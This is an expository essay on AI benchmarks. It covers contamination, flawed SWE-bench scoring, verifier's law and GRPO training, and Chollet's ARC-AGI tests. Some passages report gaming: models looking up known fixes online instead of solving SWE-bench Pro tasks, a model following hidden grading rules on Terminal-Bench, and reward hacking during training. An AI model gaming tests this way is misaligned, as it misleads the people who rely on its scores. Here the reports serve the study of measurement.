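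Developers who use an ordinary benchmark to choose between model versions have the same problem, because each choice favours whatever happens to work on those particular items. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of one test among the ways that information about it reaches a model, even if no test item enters the training data.

### Faulty scoring and the end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects, mostly simple bug fixes. A model receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers checked the tasks, and it soon became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons for abandoning it.

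The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct code because it differed in some detail from the original fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the description. For example, one task's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

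The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were invalid. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI also found that models had prior knowledge of some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not require, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, and each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task's wording in some cases. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so we don't know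 how many points this knowledge added to each score.

The two faults reinforce each other. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a good programmer who has never seen the original fix will fail, while a model that remembers the fix can pass. Further gains near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a contaminated test keeps most of its value in its hardest items, because these are less likely to be in the training data. This argument is reasonable if the items are sound, but many of the hardest items on SWE-bench Verified were hard because they were faulty.

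Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that writes extra tests to catch plausible but wrong solutions to the same 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions, lowered the top five systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points, and changed the rank of every system in the top 30. Even correct code may not be good enough for real use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) finds that project maintainers would reject many solutions that pass.

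OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but it also had a loophole. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the programming-tool company Cursor, that 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The fix was often available on the web or in the project's history. Hyrax (2026) reports that when Cursor closed off both sources, Opus's score fell by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by one. The effect thus depends heavily on the model, and it can change a ranking even if no model has memorised anything.

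### What the score is supposed to mean

A test with no leaked items and no scoring errors can still mislead people who read too much into the result. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticised AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general intelligence. This is a problem of construct validity, because a high score on particular tasks is evidence of general ability only if someone can show that the tasks represent it.

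In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark makers try to show this. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, using keywords, then a language model, and finally human reviewers. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about how each paper defined the ability, where the tasks came from, how the scoring worked and what evidence supported the conclusions.

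About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper reached only moderate agreement (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, the lack of error estimates alone casts doubt on many published rankings.

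AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a popular source of questions for testing models. Students take the exam without a calculator, so the exam writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score doesn't show how a model handles awkward ones. Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the ability precisely, choose representative tasks, test for contamination and analyse the errors that models make. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. It is less suitable as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

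Researchers can also check whether a test correlates with other tests of the same ability and not with tests of different abilities. The strong correlations between benchmarks behind Epoch's index make the second condition hard to meet. If scores on a "reasoning" benchmark correlate with scores on almost every other benchmark, it may be measuring something real, but we have little basis for calling that reasoning in particular.

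### How models do on new problems

The best reply to this view is that leading models also solve problems they cannot have seen. In 2024, their scores dropped little on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the models' developers had been more careful about contamination, but noted that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. It seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just one model. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen some of the test.

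Another well-known result against the models has weakened. The GSM-Symbolic study had reported large drops in models' scores when researchers altered school mathematics problems, for example by adding irrelevant details. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two Claude models. Most of the drop disappeared once the paper excluded problems where the extra detail might reasonably have affected the answer.

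Programming has new tests too, including DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, they never submitted the solutions to the software projects, and the models work without internet access, so there is no published fix to remember or look up. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. That could be a sign of fitting to the older test, but DeepSWE is also harder, and a weak model could score zero for that reason alone.

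Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts rechecked leading physics benchmarks and found that errors in the questions and grading had substantially understated what the best models could do. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate about as fast as public ones, which suggests that leaked answers are not the main cause of saturation.

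These replies rule out the strongest version of the view, in which high scores are mostly memory. Fitting is still a good explanation for many differences between models, especially when one leads by a few points or does much better on old tests than on new ones. It also explains why a new test may not stay informative for long. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an experiment in which researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks somewhat harder, but Kimi showed a more specific sign of fitting on another test, Terminal-Bench. It stated hidden grading rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In an earlier audit, Kimi kept following such a rule even after researchers edited the task to contradict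 it.

Practice on similar problems is the hardest kind of fitting to rule out, because it produces real gains that carry over to new problems of the same type. A developer could train a model on a million programming exercises without including any test items. The model would then do well on new programming tests, but we could infer little from its scores about how much it had improved at other work.

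## The view that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked

Some researchers think automatic checking explains much of why AI improves faster at some tasks than others, because recent gains come mainly from training in which a program separates a model's good attempts from its bad ones. A program can mark a million programming exercises, but no existing program can reliably mark a million business plans.

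The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this view its best-known form in July 2025, in the blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

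Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He writes that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. On other tasks, it can improve only by generalising from what it has practised or by weaker means such as imitation.

### Five conditions for easy training

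Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. *Objective truth* means everyone agrees which solutions are good. Checking is *fast* if it takes seconds, and *scalable* if many solutions can be checked at once. *Low noise* means the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution. A *continuous reward* lets the check rank solutions from worse to better instead of only passing or failing them. The table applies these properties to four tasks.

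| Condition | Sudoku | Software patch | Essay | Diet study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly | Readers disagree | Yes, for a chosen health outcome |
| Fast to check | Under a second | Seconds to hours | Minutes | Years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes, with enough computers | Only with many graders | Only with many participants |
| Low noise | Yes | Depends on the tests | No | Only in a large, careful study |
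| Continuous reward | Yes, by counting broken rules | Yes, by counting tests passed | Yes, as a mark | Yes, as the size of the effect |

The software patch is easy to check as long as its tests are good, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that they often are not. The diet study has a true answer, but finding it is very slow. Wei's example is the advice "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to write but years to test.

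The essay poses a different problem because people disagree about what makes an essay good. If 60% of readers prefer essay A to essay B, a program that always ranks A higher contradicts the other 40%, and one that always ranks B higher contradicts 60%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that where people disagree, no fixed pass-or-fail check can be right for all of them. If the reward comes from a different reader each time, the same essay earns different rewards, which adds noise to training.

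### How a model learns from a verifier

The training method behind this view is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make models more helpful, but the rewards came from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that reward model with a function that checks the answer.

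Many developers do this with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round of it works as follows:

1. The developer picks a question with a known answer, such as a competition problem whose answer is 204.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. The verifier compares each final answer with the key and gives it a reward *r* of 1 or 0.
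4. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
6. The updated model moves on to new questions.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, and if only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65.

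The size of each adjustment depends on the ratio *ρ* between the new and the old probability of an answer. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the algorithm gains by making a correct answer up to 20% more likely, but nothing by going further in the same update. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Both keep a few lucky answers from changing the model too much.

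GRPO gives every word in an answer the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Every word in a correct answer therefore gets +1.73, including words in false starts that the model later corrected and in bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number.

If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, none scores higher than the others. The standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out, so the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. At 98%, only about 15% do. A question that a model nearly always gets right is therefore almost useless for training as well as for measurement. The variance of the rewards, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, is the same expression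 that gives an item's information about ability. Very hard questions have the same problem, which is one reason progress on them takes so much computing.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, where *p* is the success rate on each. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% on a hard question counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on a medium one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division and maximises the average of *p* itself, which would be the benchmark score if the training questions were the benchmark's own.

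### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed publicly how well this works when it released its model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which started from a base model and learned without human-written solutions. The researchers rewarded it only for correct results and for using the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when they took the most common of many answers to each problem. Its answers also became longer, and it started to check its steps and try other approaches, although the researchers had not rewarded these habits directly.

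The training took 10,400 updates. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the whole run used about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent five minutes grading each answer would need more than 200 years of full-time work.

Leaked AIME problems in the base model's training data can't easily explain the improvement, because the base model had already been trained on that data when it scored 15.6%. Practice on similar problems is a more likely contributor. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to finish an answer in the required form, which base models often do badly.

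R1 improved less at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that software tests took too long to run, so they did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. This fits Wei's condition that checking should be fast, but slow checking can be a temporary obstacle. By early 2026, the best models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 49.2%.

DeepSeek trained the full R1 model in several stages, and comparing scores before and after two of them gives a better test of the law. One stage used reasoning tasks with automatic checks. The final stage combined such tasks with general requests, for which a reward model scored the answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and an AI model judges the replies.

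| Test | Before reasoning stage | After reasoning stage | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on checkable reasoning tasks raised the mathematics score by 15 points and had mixed effects on open-ended requests. The final stage showed the opposite pattern, with large gains on the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. These gains fit poorly with a strict version of verifier's law, because the requests have no answer key and the general training took only 400 updates.

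They may overstate the improvement, however. DeepSeek had trained the reward model on another AI model's preferences, collected using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward closely resembled the test. Guo and colleagues also found that longer training against the reward model could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. Because of this risk, they had avoided reward models for reasoning tasks.

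### Answer keys as training material

*ReSyn* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates practice tasks for reasoning models, each with a question and a verifier, the same two parts as a benchmark item. Developers can therefore use any published benchmark with automatic scoring as a template for a training environment. They can write thousands of new questions of the same kind, score the answers in the same way and train on them without using any of the benchmark's own items.

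Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that benchmarks that didn't meet them would have struggled to become popular. Researchers choose tests they can score quickly and reliably. Those properties also make the tasks easy to train on, so the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to improve.

This can make average benchmark scores a poor guide to general progress. Suppose models improve by 20 points a year on checkable work and by 5 points on everything else. If checkable tasks make up 90% of the benchmarks but only 10% of real work, the average benchmark score rises by 18.5 points a year, while performance on real work rises by 6.5. These numbers are invented, but benchmarks will overstate progress whenever checkable tasks make up a larger share of them than of real work and models improve faster on those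 tasks.

Some tasks can be checked only because somebody has already done them. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that contain their own check, such as a programming task with tests, from problems that need an answer key. Without the key, checking a proposed answer to an AIME problem is almost as hard as solving the problem. A developer can use keys during training, but a user with a new problem usually has none and must rely on the model having learned a method that generalises.

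When solutions to a problem can be checked automatically, the model doesn't need to generalise to other problems. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes many solutions to a single problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. One problem is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Wei notes that focusing on a single problem would be overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a model must do well on new problems. But one good solution is enough if the problem is unsolved and valuable.

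Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, orders tasks by how quickly real-world results show whether they succeeded. A computer program would come early because it either runs or crashes within seconds. An advertising campaign would come later because the sales figures take weeks to arrive, and a new diet would come later still.

R1-Zero shows why the delay in grading matters. DeepSeek collected its answers in batches of 8,192, so the 5.3 million answers took about 650 rounds. Each round needed the model from the round before, so the rounds could not run at the same time. If the grades had taken a week to arrive, training would have taken at least twelve and a half years, even with unlimited graders. If each round had required waiting for five-year diet studies, training would have taken more than 3,000 years.

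When the result of a task takes a long time to arrive, developers can train the model on a quick prediction of that result instead, but the model then learns to produce answers that are predicted to do well, including those where the prediction is wrong.

### How far the law holds

No one has measured whether the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Researchers would need a number for each to test this. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper about human effort in AI-assisted work, gives verifiability a value between 0 and 1, but only as an assumption. Wei's five conditions don't provide a number for verifiability either, because they don't show how to compare a fast, noisy check with a slow, exact one.

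The law makes more sense as a ranking, in which AI tends to improve sooner at tasks that are easier to check. Wei supports it by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But if almost every benchmark is easy to verify, there are few hard-to-verify ones to compare them with. We would see the same record if AI were improving equally fast at everything.

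*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It uses thousands of workers' evaluations of how well AI does tasks from the labour market, and estimates that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the failure rate of the best models fell from about 95% to 2.4% in fourteen months, halving every two to three months. AI improved faster on the maths problems, as Wei would expect, but the size of the gap is less informative because Epoch AI corrected and removed problems during that time, and because scores climb faster on a test whose problems are all about equally hard. AI also improved quickly by most standards on the work tasks, even though they have no answer key.

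An easy check doesn't guarantee progress. A computer can test a password guess instantly, but a wrong guess teaches nothing because the test doesn't show how close it was. This is why Wei's fifth condition matters. Most benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples gives a graded score. That helps only if some attempts succeed. Progress also depends on developers deciding to train on a task, which may be why it did not speed up on WeirdML, even though WeirdML is scored automatically.

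Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, such as by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar approach for law, in which a language model would suggest a legal analysis and a formal verifier would accept or reject each step, as proof checkers do in mathematics. This could catch steps that don't follow from the rules. But someone still has to translate the rules into a formal language, and when a statute requires "reasonable care", much of the legal disagreement is about how to translate that phrase.

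The model can also exploit any added check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of RLVR is that it avoids reward-model errors, but warns that a program can pass weak tests without being correct. During training, such a program gets the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more common.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The importance of verifier's law also depends on how much valuable work is easier to check than to do. Wei acknowledges that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

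*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how well language models judge solutions to different kinds of problems. Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which a set of true-or-false values must satisfy many conditions, were easy to judge relative to how hard they were to solve. Matrix multiplication was not. The paper says that checking a product offers no shortcut, but Freivalds' algorithm provides one by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results. So how easy a task is to check depends partly on whether the checker knows a good method.

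The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that work is rarely easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts this with the view of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expects checking to be easy enough that people can safely delegate a great deal of work to AI. Wentworth argues that most goods in an ordinary house have faults the owner would have paid to avoid, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know what to look for.

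Some of Wentworth's examples are even harder to check. Nobody can write a test of which refrigerator best serves a person's long-term values, because people don't know their own values precisely enough. If 100 workers each build one part of a product and it fails, a worker may be unable to find out whether their part was at fault. Someone who pays for software could in principle ask for a formal proof that it works, but stating exactly what the software should do can take as much effort as writing it.

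Commenters on the post replied that these cases differ too much to support one general rule. Air conditioners are probably much harder to assess than mathematical proofs. One commenter distinguished problems that are hard to compute from problems that nobody has defined. For example, we know how to count every solution to a logic formula, though it may take enormously long, but no known procedure picks the best refrigerator. Another argued that buyers only need to choose something that improves their lives, not find every fault.

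Checking a program can be harder than writing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word and finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. The usual reply is that a customer doesn't need such a method, because they can reject any program that doesn't come with a clear proof that it stops and ask for a simpler one.

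Proof checkers work this way. Lean rejects every argument it cannot confirm, including many a mathematician would accept. Developers can tolerate this because the model will produce more attempts. The approach is less useful for choosing a refrigerator or a business strategy, because almost no option comes with a proof that it is good. A strict checker would reject nearly all of them, and loosening it would let through the hidden faults that worry Wentworth.

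## The view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new tasks

DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training before reaching a high score in a mathematics competition. A good student can reach the same score with a tiny fraction of that practice. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks a measure of intelligence should capture this difference.

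### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, for example by supplying the knowledge themselves. An engineer who works out how to solve a type of IQ question can write the method into a program. The program then gets full marks, but the only intelligence involved was the engineer's.

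The other way is unlimited practice. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge table of situations in a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entry and makes the move stored there. With enough entries it plays well, but it has learned nothing that would help it play a different game.

One of Chollet's real examples is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to win within days. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

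Chollet accepts that a person's skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks. A chess program may play well without such abilities.

### The parts of the definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. To make this exact, he uses *algorithmic complexity*, H(s), which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces s. H(s | t) is the length when the program can use t for free, so it is small if t already contains most of s. If Sol is the shortest program that performs a task well enough, the parts of the definition are:

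- *Scope*: the set of tasks on which we compare systems, with a weight for how much we value each.
- *Priors* (P): the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts on the task, or [H(Sol) − H(Sol | system)] / H(Sol).
- *Experience* (E): the useful new information that practice offers, added up over all the steps and divided by H(Sol). If a system fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the lesson counts again.
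- *Generalisation difficulty* (G): the share of the solution still missing when we have both the starting system and the shortest program that handles all the practice examples perfectly.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (G) with points on a line. During practice, a learner finds that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the test point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. The shortest rule that fits the practice data may therefore not be enough for the test, and G measures how much is missing.

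Leaving out some averaging over different courses of practice, a system's intelligence on one task is

value × skill × G / (P + E)

and its intelligence over the whole scope is the average across tasks.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar board game until both win equally often, and value × skill is 1 for each. Both start with 10% of the solution (P = 0.1), and G is 0.4. Each practice game offers 5% of the solution. The fast learner needs 10 games, so its E is 0.5 and it scores 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The slow learner picks up less from each game and needs 100, each offering the same 5% again, so its E is 5 and it scores 0.4 / 5.1 = 0.08. A benchmark would score them equally, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is more than eight times as intelligent on this task.

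A third program, whose developer wrote the winning strategy into it, would need no practice. But it would start with the complete solution, so both G and its score would be zero.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet presents the definition as one useful option among several and intends it to guide the design of tests.

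### A puzzle with three examples

If we can't measure priors, we can try to keep them equal. Chollet does this with *core knowledge*, a theory from developmental psychology about the assumptions that people are born with. It covers objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and being inside something. A test that requires nothing else should give no advantage to people who have studied more or to models trained on more text.

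The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, and then a new input. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the output for the new input, with the right size and every cell correct. Chollet's original rules allow three attempts.

In one puzzle, the input contains several shapes and the output contains only one of them. Suppose the first example has three blue shapes, two red ones and a green one, and the output is blue. The rule could be "keep the blue shape" or "keep the most common shape". If red is the most common in the second example and the output is red, the blue rule is wrong. The third example might rule out "keep the largest shape". The test-taker then counts the shapes in the new input and draws the most common one. This requires seeing objects and counting to a small number. Because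 every puzzle has a different rule, solving one helps little with the next.

Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that they would be new to the developer as well as to the system, since a developer who knows a puzzle's rule can write it into the program. Chollet calls success on such tasks *developer-aware generalisation*.

He also acknowledged that the test does not quantify generalisation difficulty and marks each puzzle only right or wrong. He suggested that a better test would let the test-taker interact with a task and count how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the grids and made the rules harder, but ARC-AGI-3 (2026) is close to what he suggested.

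### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model's instructions say only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action. They do not explain how to win or what the actions do.

In the game ls20, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has four actions. Trying one moves a block, so the player can infer that they control the block and that the actions are directions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes what the player of an early version then had to discover. One object changes the shape of a "key", and the exit opens only when the key has the right shape. A counter shows the steps left, and the level restarts when they run out. The second level adds objects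 that refill the counter, and the third adds the key's colour. The only feedback is that the level ends when the player solves it. Someone who moves at random beats the first level about once in 355 tries.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, they considered the games too similar. This is a practical version of Chollet's comparison of program lengths.

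Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the rest. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, which pose a small risk of leaks because they run on their developers' computers. The last 55 are for a prize competition, and very few people outside the foundation have access to them.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Each person had one attempt at a game, so that the results would reflect learning and not memory. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, 145 of which (42%) reached the end. In the game ls20, six of 13 people finished all seven levels. Some of the others may have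 run out of time, since the testers allowed at most 30 minutes per attempt.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for a level compares the number of actions *a* that the model used with a human baseline *h*, the median among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula as

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The baseline for the first level of ls20 is about 10 actions. A model that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 0.25. Without the square, it would score 0.5, which the designers considered too generous for a player that wastes half its moves. A model that takes six actions would score 2.78, but the cap reduces this to 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for many bad levels.

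Later levels count for more. In a game with seven levels, the weights run from 1 to 7 and add up to 28, so the first level makes up about 4% of the game's score and the last makes up 25%. A model that completes only the first six levels can score at most 75%. The final score is the average over all the games. In official runs, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level, by which point finishing it would earn only 4% of that level's credit.

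The number of actions stands in for the experience term in Chollet's formula. The human baseline partly corrects for difficulty, since the model is allowed more actions on levels where people need more. Thinking time doesn't affect the score, so a model that computes for an hour before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

### What a model already knows

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but the test counts only the experience gained during the game. Before the game starts, a language model has already trained on descriptions of many video games and then practised on other tasks, all of which belongs to its priors. Chollet wrote in 2019 that quantifying priors would generally be impractical. He also wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, which, taken literally, excludes every current frontier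 model.

The designers try to solve this by making games in which outside knowledge is useless. That works for facts, since knowing chemistry does not help anyone open the exit in ls20, but habits from other games are harder to exclude. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, tried to write programs that solved two of the preview games and noticed how much knowledge went into even simple functions. One function counted the remaining steps by finding small purple dots near the top of the screen. A person who has played video games quickly guesses what the dots mean, but that knowledge is hardly innate. The adults who set the human baseline also had years of such experience, which nobody counted.

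The gap matters more now that the best models match people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people. Astra may be as efficient as people at learning unfamiliar games, or its training may have left it less to learn in them, and the number of actions would be the same either way.

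### Whether the test favours people

Other researchers have tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring it across all possible environments on a single scale. Chollet rejects this because people are specialists too. We are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but worse than a very simple program at finding the longest one. We would appear unintelligent on a test full of longest-route problems. Someone has to choose the tasks, and Chollet thinks we can currently make meaningful assessments only with tasks relevant to humans.

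This is a good reason to use human priors in a test of human-like intelligence. It also limits what a low score means, since a system could fail at ARC-AGI and still learn efficiently within a different scope of tasks.

The format in which a model receives the game can put it at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. A person sees coloured shapes, while a model may get 4,096 numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in both forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions with the numbers but finished in 12 to 24 with a picture, which would earn a score between 17% and 69%. This was a single trial of one model on one level, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format is not what holds models back, because models did well on some games through the same interface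 once researchers gave them a suitable strategy. That shows that models can read the grid, but they may still waste actions working out what is on it.

### When the format is no longer new

Even when a benchmark's puzzles are new, developers who know their format can generate similar puzzles and train on them, as they can with any checkable benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the rules a private puzzle is likely to use. Developers can then use training data to raise a model's skill at ARC-AGI, in the way Chollet warned about, without seeing a test item.

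The foundation believes that this happened to its first two tests, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model had evidently seen ARC-AGI data, but we can't tell from this how much its score benefited.

The private games in ARC-AGI-3 use different mechanics from the public ones to make such practice less useful. They still share the grid, the small set of actions, the easy first level and the gradual introduction of one idea at a time, all of which a model can learn to expect. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect the training data of commercial models. Chollet's long-term suggestion was a "teacher" program that continually generates new kinds of tasks, drawing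 on the real world for variety.

### Whether efficiency matters if the result is the same

Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when we only want a system to do a particular task. A company that wants a chess program, for example, has no reason to care how many games the program played in training. Efficient learning matters when the task changes, or when nobody could have prepared for it.

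Efficient learning also matters when practice is expensive. Nobody can run millions of diet studies, so a system must learn to design them well from very few examples. Efficient learning would therefore often be most valuable for the tasks that are hardest to check quickly.

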